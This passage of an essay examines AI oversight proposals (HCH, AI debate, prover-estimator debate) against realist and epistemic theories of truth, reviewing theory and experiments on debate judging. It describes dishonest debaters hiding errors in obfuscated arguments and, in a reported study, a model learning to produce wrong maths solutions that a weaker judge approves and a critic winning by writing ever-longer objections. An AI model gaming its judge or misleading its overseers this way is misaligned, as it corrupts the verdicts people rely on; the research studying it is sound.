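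HCH, as Christiano defines it, consists only of Hugh and his machine. Ought states that the basic scheme assumes the question arrives complete, the copies can't get more information from the world, and they affect the world only through the final answer. The 1,111 copies therefore start with what Hugh knew and what the question contains. They can notice things he had overlooked and draw conclusions he would never have had time to reach, but they can't make new observations of the world.

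The bent coin landed heads, but however long Hugh's copies study the record of its earlier tosses, they will answer "tails", and the biconditional would make that answer true. Christiano's own example is the mass of Mars. The person's considered judgment about it won't be accurate unless she already knows enough to work it out or can find out in a few days.

He doubts that this is a real drawback, because he expects the machine to ask "What should I do?" and the answer can be "Do an experiment." He could have defined considered judgment to include the results of every possible experiment, but the machine would still have to do the experiment before it could act on the result. This is a good defence of HCH as a training target, but it doesn't help a theory of truth, because Mars has a certain mass whether or not anyone needs to know it. A theorist who adds the results of all possible experiments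 comes much closer to Peirce, but developers can no longer approximate her evaluator by having people think.

Ought considers giving the copies some contact with the world. A search engine or an encyclopedia causes little trouble, since one copy's search doesn't change what another will find. But if the copies are examining the painted-over portrait, one may dissolve the signature while another is about to read it. Ought suggests a special pointer that only one copy can hold at a time and that can be used only once. That prevents such accidents, but the answer may still depend on which copy reaches the portrait first.

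The opposite problem arises if a trained predictor has learned facts that no person can check, which Christiano calls inaccessible information. The predictor might then have the right answer to a question and still output a different one, because its task is to predict what Hugh would say.

### Eleven judges or one

A thousand copies of a person may be no more reliable than one, because they may all make the same errors. Suppose eleven judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98.8% of the time, since at least six judges would have to be wrong at once for it to fail. If all eleven make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

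Copies of one person make some errors of each kind. If Hugh occasionally miscopies a digit, his copies will do so in different places, and voting will help a great deal. In the count of squares, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of a slip, and any slip spoils the final answer. The chance that none of the 1,111 copies slips is about 1 in 70,000. If five copies do each job from the same information and send up the majority's answer, the chance that no group sends up a wrong answer is about 98.9%.

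But suppose Hugh has believed since school that 8 × 8 = 66. Every copy who squares 38 or 538 will conclude that the result ends in 6 and leave that number out. The tree's final answer will be that there are two such numbers instead of four. Having five copies, or five thousand, vote on each job would not help, because they all have the same false belief. Their unanimous votes would even make the answer look more reliable than it is.

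### Breaking errors into pieces

Decomposition is more promising for HCH than voting because it may expose mistakes that voting can't. If a copy who misremembers 8 × 8 asks for the sum of eight eights, he will get 64 and see that something is wrong with his multiplication tables. *Implementing our considered judgment* compares this to computing with unreliable parts. It works only if the checks remove more errors than they introduce. Christiano's intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them, and that with unlimited copies in the ideal case, they can check their reasoning at "very high levels of detail".

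Hugh can correct his tables this way because addition is simpler than multiplication and he is good at it. A mistaken standard of evidence is harder to correct. If he thinks that nobody ever confesses to a crime they didn't commit, his copies can divide a murder case into a thousand questions, and every copy who sees the confession will still treat it as proof. One of them would have to ask whether innocent people confess, and then find an argument or an example that Hugh accepts. He might well know of one, but he would have to doubt the belief before he looked for it, and his copies give each other little reason to doubt it because they all share it.

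Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asks what Hugh gains if he only ever passes on smaller questions. Even if the machine is faster than he is, he gets the answer he would have reached alone, only sooner. This is roughly right for the count of squares, which Hugh could do himself in a few days. For problems that would take him thousands of years, it may overstate what HCH can do, because no copy ever thinks for that long. A person who did might develop concepts that nobody could explain to a new copy in a day.

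Dividing the work may itself cause some mistakes. Ought notes that every copy might act sensibly on what he can see while the whole computation goes wrong, because no copy sees all of it. It suggests letting copies inspect a record of the entire tree. But the record would be enormous, so they would have to inspect it in small pieces too, and they might do this badly if they were bad at solving large problems piece by piece.

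A large tree also gives persuasive errors many chances to arise. Suppose one copy far down decides that whoever is at the top urgently needs to hear some alarming claim, and puts it in his reply. If the argument is convincing enough, the copy above him passes it on, and so does the next. Among billions of replies, the ones that reach the top may be those that Hugh finds hardest to resist, even though every copy is honestly trying to help. A defender can answer that the copies all want the same thing, unlike the members of a real bureaucracy, and that with unlimited labour most of them could spend all their time checking the others. How well such checking works is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study with people who each see only a fragment of a problem. But the checkers in HCH are also copies of Hugh, so if an argument persuades the other copies because of one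 of his blind spots, it will persuade the checkers too.

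## Debate: the answer that wins under best play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes, whereas the copies in HCH all try to help and gain nothing by exposing one another's mistakes.

### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss, so developers can train a system by having it play against itself. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

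Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters to the choice. That line is evidence about all the others because each debater has picked the strongest reply available at every turn.

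To see what best play settles, let Alice defend an answer *a* to a question *q* while Bob tries to defeat it. Her statements are x₁, x₂ and so on, and his replies are y₁, y₂ and so on. V is the judge's verdict, which equals 1 if the judge sides with Alice. Her answer wins under best play if

> ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … ∃xₙ ∀yₙ: V(q, a, x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = 1

In words, the formula is true if Alice can make an opening statement and then respond to each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that the judge decides for her. If the formula is false, Bob can win whatever she says. When both play this well, the outcome is a debate equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better with this judge by changing strategy.

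The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters may do best in equilibrium by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regard the assumption as empirical, and the evidence is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved a weaker model's verdicts in three of five pairings.

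### Adding eight numbers

Suppose the question is what 4, 7, −3, 5, 2, 6, 1 and 8 add up to. The right answer is 30. The judge has time to check a few simple additions but can look at only one number on the list.

Alice states a total, cuts the list in half and states a total for each half. The two new totals must add up to the first. Bob chooses the half he disputes, and Alice cuts that in half too. After three cuts they reach a single number, which the judge looks up. Alice wins if it matches what she said. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a range too large for anyone to check one by one.

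If Alice says 30, she can give true figures at every stage, and Bob has no winning reply. If she says 36, she has to misstate the sum of at least one half, because the true sums are 13 and 17. The table shows what happens if she puts all of the extra 6 in the first half.

| Numbers in dispute | True total | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, −3, 5, 2, 6, 1, 8 | 30 | 36 |
| 4, 7, −3, 5 | 13 | 19 |
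| −3, 5 | 2 | 8 |
| −3 | −3 | 3 |

At the last step the judge sees −3 on the list, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra 6 somewhere else or spread it around, but after every cut at least one part would still be wrong, and Bob would choose it.

Now suppose the judge reads −3 as 3. If Alice says 36 and makes the claims in the table, the judge will check the list at the last step and agree with her. If she says 30, she loses, because her figures have to add up to 30 and the judge's readings add up to 36. They must differ somewhere, and Bob can steer the debate there. If she has told the truth throughout, he steers it to the −3.

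V already covers everything that a debater may say to the judge. If the rules allow Alice to tell the judge to look for the minus sign, and the judge would listen, 30 wins again. The mistakes that decide debates are the ones that survive every argument either debater could make within the limit.

The equilibrium therefore depends on the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call a judge of yes-or-no questions valid if exactly one answer to each question has a winning strategy. They treat the winning answer as the truth that the debaters have to learn. A judge who always reads −3 as 3 can still be valid, but one who lets Alice win whatever she says is not, because both answers then win.

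As in HCH, random slips do less harm than fixed mistakes. Suppose a judge misreads any number 5% of the time. A judge who adds up the list alone has about a 66% chance of reading all eight numbers correctly. In the debate the judge reads only one number, so an honest debater wins at least 95% of the time. But a fixed mistake about one of the eight numbers does more damage under best play than its share of the list suggests. Bob would reach the −3 in one debate out of eight if he picked halves at random, but he reaches it every time if he knows about the mistake.

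### Winning strategies in logic

Logicians used games to define truth and validity long before anyone proposed AI debate. Jaakko Hintikka described a game in which one player tries to verify a sentence and the other tries to falsify it. For example, the sentence might be "for every number on the list, some number on the list is at least as large", where the largest number on the list is 8. The falsifier picks a number for "every", say 7, and the verifier then picks one for "some". If she picks 8, she wins, because 8 is at least as large as 7. Picking 8 wins whatever number the falsifier chooses, so she has a winning strategy. For Hintikka, a sentence is true if and only if the verifier has such a strategy.

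His definition has the same alternating form as the value of a debate, but it has no judge. Play stops at a sentence too simple to allow further moves, and the verifier wins if that sentence is true of the things the game is about. So the game explains the truth of complicated sentences in terms of the truth of simple ones. A realist can accept this definition because a winning strategy may exist even if no player could ever find it.

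In the late 1950s, the German logician Paul Lorenzen proposed a game for validity, which is truth by virtue of logical form alone. A proponent defends a claim against an opponent, and may assert a simple sentence only if the opponent has already asserted it. For example, the claim might be "if there is a chair in the study, then there is a chair in the study". The opponent attacks it by asserting that there is a chair in the study, and the proponent wins by repeating that assertion. Neither player has to look in the study, because the final move depends only on what the opponent has asserted and the rules about who may say what.

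In an AI debate, the judge's verdict decides the final move. If the judge reads every number correctly, the debate about the total has the same winner as a Hintikka-style game played on the list. If the judge reads −3 as 3, the debate has the same winner as that game played on a list with 3 in place of −3. A realist would say that 36 is the right answer to a question about that other list.

### What best play can settle

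Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by comparing it with complexity classes, which group questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They model the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a program can answer alone form the class P.

A judge can do more if someone offers an answer to check. Suppose the question is whether some of the eight numbers add up to 20. The judge may have to try up to 255 selections to find out, but a judge who is shown 7, 5 and 8 only has to add them. Questions whose "yes" answers can be checked this way form the class NP. If the answer is "no", there may be no short proof to show the judge.

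An opponent helps the judge further. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, Alice can name one and Bob can try to name a better one, so only the best destination wins under best play, even though the judge could never have ranked them all. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins under perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

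The judge does not have to read most of the debate. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which give the step's location. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any question debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

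These results assume debaters who can compute without limit, and Irving and colleagues present the comparison only as an analogy. The main theorem states that for each problem in PSPACE, *some* polynomial-time judge makes the right answer win. It doesn't guarantee that any particular judge will do so for every problem in PSPACE. For example, a program that reads −3 as 3 can run in polynomial time and still pick the wrong answer. The mathematicians can choose a suitable judge because they already know what a correct final step looks like, but developers have to use the people they can hire.

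### When the honest debater runs out of turns

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the world as a list of features, all known to both debaters. Each argument reveals one feature, and the debaters don't lie about features because the judge could check and punish them. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly, but hears only N arguments from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer.

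If the question depends on N features or fewer, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, it may not be. Suppose Alice correctly claims that ten old padlocks are all locked, but has only nine turns, one too few to prove this. The judge knows that only 1% of such padlocks are locked, and that whether one is locked is independent of the others. Alice shows that nine are locked, while Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge still thinks there is only a 1% chance that the tenth is locked, and so is 99% sure that Alice's claim is false.

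Other questions make the judge's opinion unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of padlocks are locked. If each padlock has a 50% chance of being locked, the judge stays at 50% until the last one is checked. If locked padlocks are rare, the judge is always nearly sure that no more will turn up, so each new one swings him from one confident answer to the other. A dishonest debater can also stall. He might say that the key witness was abroad that month, and his opponent then has to use her next turn to show that the witness flew home for a day. If he has enough objections like this, she never gets to her main argument.

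Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each one then shifts the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the judge has already heard, and each debater presents their strongest evidence first. The judge's final odds can still differ from what all the evidence supports. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. Alice has four pieces of evidence that multiply the odds in her favour by 8, 4, 4 and 4, and Bob has two that divide them by 16 and 2. If they get two turns each, both shift the odds by a factor of 32, and the judge ends at 50%. All the evidence supports Alice by 16 to 1, or about 94%.

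In this part of the model, Kovařík and Carey count 94% as the correct answer because all the evidence together supports it. They are measuring how much worse a short debate does than a complete one. A probability that all the evidence supports still counts as correct when that evidence is misleading, as the bent coin's record was on the toss that landed heads.

They also suggest that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But a debate can pass this test and still go wrong. For example, the judge who reads −3 as 3 will favour 36 whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey leave judges who start with the wrong probabilities to future work.

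### Errors that neither debater can find

In the eight-number game, Bob always knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tried debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can run a test that shows the number has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factors below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number by repeating the process, and nobody knows a practical way to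 factor it.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint against her, saying that the proof behind her test must contain a mistake, although he can't say where. In both cases the judge sees one debater defend a long argument and the other insist that it contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his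 answer, then does the same with more claims. If his answer is wrong, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but he doesn't know which ones any better than his opponent does.

An honest argument, like the dishonest one, can be long and depend on every step. For example, an expert may be justified in being 90% confident because she has seen hundreds of similar cases, yet be unable to write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check.

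An unlimited debater would find the factor and win, so the PSPACE result avoids this problem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with limited debaters, we can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In their comparison with complexity classes, this shrinks what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions where a judge can check a "yes" answer from a written argument, with a small chance of error.

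How much this matters for a theory of truth depends on what "best play" means. If it means perfect play, the true answer about RSA-2048 wins, and obfuscation only widens the approximation gap. If it means the best that debaters with limited computing power can do, a false answer may win, in which case a theory that equates truth with winning would be wrong about a fact of arithmetic. A theorist who equates the two therefore has to define best play as perfect play, even though no developer can train perfect debaters.

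### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider tasks that people could check by judging every step of a long procedure. Alice writes down all the steps and their results, Bob may point to one that he says is wrong, and people judge only that step. An honest debater can win with little more computing than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the procedure.

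People don't always agree, so the paper also gives a version with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, several people look at the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a flaw is close enough to it. This version works well only if small changes in human judgment can't add up to a large change in the review's conclusion. If shifting every judgment by one percentage point could shift the conclusion by K points, the number of judgments needed grows with the square of K.

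The paper also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that someone could write out a complete argument that people can check. The second assumption is demanding because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own computation is short.

In these theorems, the correct answer is whatever the full procedure would yield given the human judgments. The theorems show that a short debate can match a complete human review, which closes one part of the approximation gap. If everyone who reads the caffeine study overlooks the same flaw, the review and the debate reach the same wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem what happens when human judgment is wrong about some questions.

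### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short path through a large argument but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong his estimate was, but she earns it only if she gets the direction right. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

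Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again among ten further subclaims, his estimate at the next level will probably be off by only 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation. The paper proves more generally that Bob doesn't need much more computing than Alice to find estimates she can't reliably fault, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims.

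Cautious estimates can also defeat honest arguments. If a true conclusion depends on ten independent steps and Bob gives each a 98% chance of being right, he can give the conclusion only about 82%. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single error among them would overturn it, and ρ is 50. A proof with 99 steps that are all necessary has a ρ of 99.

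Alice must also be able to answer every question that comes up in her own argument. If she can, and the argument is stable, she can expect at least a certain reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward below a known level, even if her argument is unstable. When Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability.

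If a true answer has only unstable arguments in its favour, the protocol rejects it. Best play then leads the judge to reject a truth, whereas the judge who reads −3 as 3 was led to accept a falsehood. Anyone who defines truth by this protocol must deny that some truths can be supported only by unstable arguments, and long mathematical proofs make that denial hard to believe.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which one is false. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims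 are false, and Bob picks one of those about a quarter of the time. With three levels of such claims, he catches her at least once in 64 debates on average, so over 293 debates he has a 99% chance of catching her. Checking everything at the bottom level would mean looking at 970,299 claims. Honesty is also Alice's best strategy on every question, whatever Bob does, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average and only if Bob responded well.

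Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only use of human judgment is to consult it. For an argument with three levels and 99 necessary steps at each, Bob and the judge would need to consult human judgment on the order of a million times. A better protocol would have to rely on some knowledge of how people judge, or on some other assumption about human judgment.

### Learning what the judge accepts

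Even where the right answer wins under best play, the debaters still have to learn that play in training. Lechner and colleagues note that most earlier work assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In fact, they see one verdict at a time and never the correct answers. Some problems are impossible for two competing debaters to learn this way, although two cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

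Occasional wrong verdicts can also do a lot of damage. When a learner trains on labelled examples and some labels are wrong, its error rate can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which each wrong verdict causes the learner to make many mistakes, so its error rate may stay far above the judge's. They call a verdict wrong when it departs from the judge's usual way of deciding. A judge who always reads −3 as 3 therefore gives no wrong verdicts, and debaters who learn perfectly from that judge will answer 36.

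## Judges' verdicts compared with known answers

A judge who always reads −3 as 3 won't find the mistake by reviewing old verdicts, so someone has to compare the verdicts with the known answers. Researchers who test debate make a similar comparison. They choose questions whose answers they already have, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge reaches them. Many also test consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser instead of two debaters.

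### People who already have an opinion

In the newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct beliefs people already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true statement and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research into such flights and then gave up on them.

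Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false claim. All participants then chose between the two specific statements. Next, 92 people read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and 80 others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. Everyone then chose again.

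Debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, and chance alone would rarely produce such a rise (p = 0.028). With a single adviser the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to the adviser, because the debate group started below 50% and could have improved by tossing coins. We get round this by looking at who changed their minds. Converted into numbers of people, the results of Carro and colleagues are:

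| | Began wrong, switched to right | Began right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. The single adviser also changed many minds, but about equally often in each direction, and left people more confident than the debate did. Most of the gain from debate came from the 45 people who had started with the false general claim, of whom 9 picked the true specific statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards. Even so, 39 of the 92 people chose the false statement after hearing both sides.

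Voting improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from the debate. The results were worse when the judges were copies of one AI model, some of them instructed to start from the false general claim. Three copies voting reached only 53.8%, and seven did not do significantly better. When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because those in the minority gave in to the majority, which Habermas would not count as agreement brought about by argument.

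### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Without any such instructions, single AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. The larger models' training data probably contained most of the facts already, so the debates gave them little new information.

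Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. A judge can read these problems in full but may not be able to solve them. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts against hidden tests or a hidden solution. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that the proposer defended without a critic.

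The scoring scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. In the three successful pairings, debate raised scores by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains fell to about 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges learning to reject wrong solutions. Scores in the other two pairings showed no detectable change.

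Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge had worked through the problem in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation fits another of their results. When they replaced a weak judge with one as capable as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 3, because the new judge did better on its own than the weak one had.

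The critic's first objection accounted for the whole gain, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The theoretical argument that debate can settle very hard questions depends on long exchanges, so these judges' success is not evidence for that argument.

### What earlier experiments hid from the judge

Irving and colleagues reported the first experiment in 2018. Their judge was a small program trained to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

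Arguments in words were less successful at first. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people answered questions about a passage they could see only in part, and reading arguments and counter-arguments did not make them more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and could support their claims with short quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 made the arguments instead of people, judges did equally well with either method.

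In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker model judges when the judge couldn't see the text. That year, a study led by Zachary Kenton found that debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when nothing was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked, rather than from the judge reasoning better. They also point out that an adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. In their own experiments the adviser always defended its own solution, which made it harder for debate to beat.

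### Judging one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested a procedure closer to HCH, in which no judge sees the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

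People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the arguments included subclaims, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgments, and one other choice lowered accuracy to 55%. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

Some mistakes came from dividing up the work, and HCH could fail in the same way. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which someone reading only those words could easily take to mean teenagers. The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could show this.

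### Which gap the scores measure

All these scores compare an actual judge's verdict, given after an actual debate, with the held-back answer. The experiment does not include the debate proposal's idealized evaluator, a judge who has heard the best possible play. A wrong verdict could therefore belong to the approximation gap, if a better debater would have changed the judge's mind, or to the truth gap, if this judge would have chosen wrongly even under best play.

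Michael and colleagues examined their judges' mistakes. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too soon. Better debating or more patient judging might have prevented many of these errors, so they probably belong to the approximation gap.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its solution. They used reference answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell, because the model was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When a critic debated the solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%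 instead of 72.6%, and it no longer dropped afterwards. Training on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's objections to 150 words. The judge tended to side with whoever wrote more, and in early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. Those problems must have included many that the other player had solved correctly.

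In those trials, training made the critic better at winning and the verdicts less accurate. If this continued to a debate equilibrium, the judge would reject correct solutions under best play, and anyone who defined truth by that game would have to call those solutions incorrect. Nobody trained the players that far, so this is only indirect evidence of a truth gap. But it is better evidence than a low score after a single debate, which could reflect poor debating.

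### When the answer key is wrong

The answer withheld from the judge can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. One task asked for a series with one entry for each day in a given period, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge approved them, so the scoring counted the judge as wrong. Elasky and colleagues fixed the task by rewording the question so that nine was the right answer. Another test passed only programs that saved three files under the same name, which no file system allows. An automated review of the debates found at least one problem, sometimes a minor one, in 646 of the tasks.

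Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources, such as NASA, but no specialist checked the statements. One of the general claims they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs. A biologist who thinks that only a complete, working organ counts as an organ might reject this claim, and Carro and colleagues would then have classed her as starting with a false belief.

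In the film review experiment, the answer key was explicitly based on expert opinion. Ought counted a claim as true if an expert who had read the whole review considered it at least 90% likely to be true, and as false if the expert considered it at least 90% likely to be false. When Ought reviewed 21 errors, it found that in eight of them the claim was neither clearly true nor clearly false after all.

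Judges can get credit for bad judging even when the answer key is correct. In a trial with mathematics problems by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer reached the right number through a crucial step that it hadn't proved, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. A judge who approved that solution would score a point, just as one who guessed correctly would.

### Two ways to read a held-back answer

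To score a verdict as wrong, researchers need a standard other than the verdict itself. For a realist, that standard is the truth about what happens in the story, and a judge who hasn't read it may be mistaken. An epistemic theorist will say that two judges disagree and one of them is better placed. On her view, the answer is true because people who had read the whole story would accept it, just as Putnam's visitor is in a good position to judge once she has entered the study. Ought's definition fits the general schema, with E as an expert, C as having read the entire review, and acceptance as being at least 90% sure.

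The two readings give the same scores. If 84% of verdicts match the answer key, the realist says 84% are true, and the epistemic theorist says 84% agree with what well-placed readers would accept.

The epistemic theorist can account for mistakes in the key, even though they show that the people who wrote it could be wrong. We know about the ten days in January only because somebody counted them, and the theorist can say that this person was better placed to know the answer than whoever wrote the test. A mistake that nobody could ever discover would help the realist, but no experiment could reveal one, if one exists.

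The choice of questions also excludes the cases on which realists and epistemic theorists disagree. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and Carro and colleagues required every topic to be verifiable. Both needed agreed answers in order to score the participants. But the two sides already agree about questions that well-placed people get right, and disagree about questions such as how many times Caesar sneezed, for which nobody can write an answer key.

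Experiments can still count against a particular epistemic theory. Suppose someone defines truth as whatever wins a debate under best play, but judges agree less with readers of the full story as debaters become more skilful. To keep her definition, she would have to say that the readers are wrong about what happens in the story. She would do better to make the readers her evaluator instead of the debate judge, though her theory would still be epistemic.

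I don't think any experiment of this kind could force an epistemic theorist to give that up as well. If researchers tested a judge on the bent coin, they would have to look at the coin before they could mark "tails" as wrong, and the theorist could then choose them as her evaluator. To rule out that reply, they would have to melt the coin before anyone looked, and then they would have no known answer to score the judge against.

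## The stolen diamond: what an ideal evaluator misses if realism holds

Once someone has melted the bent coin, nobody has any evidence of how it landed. AI training can face a different problem, in which an AI system has picked up evidence that the people judging its answers can't read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case.

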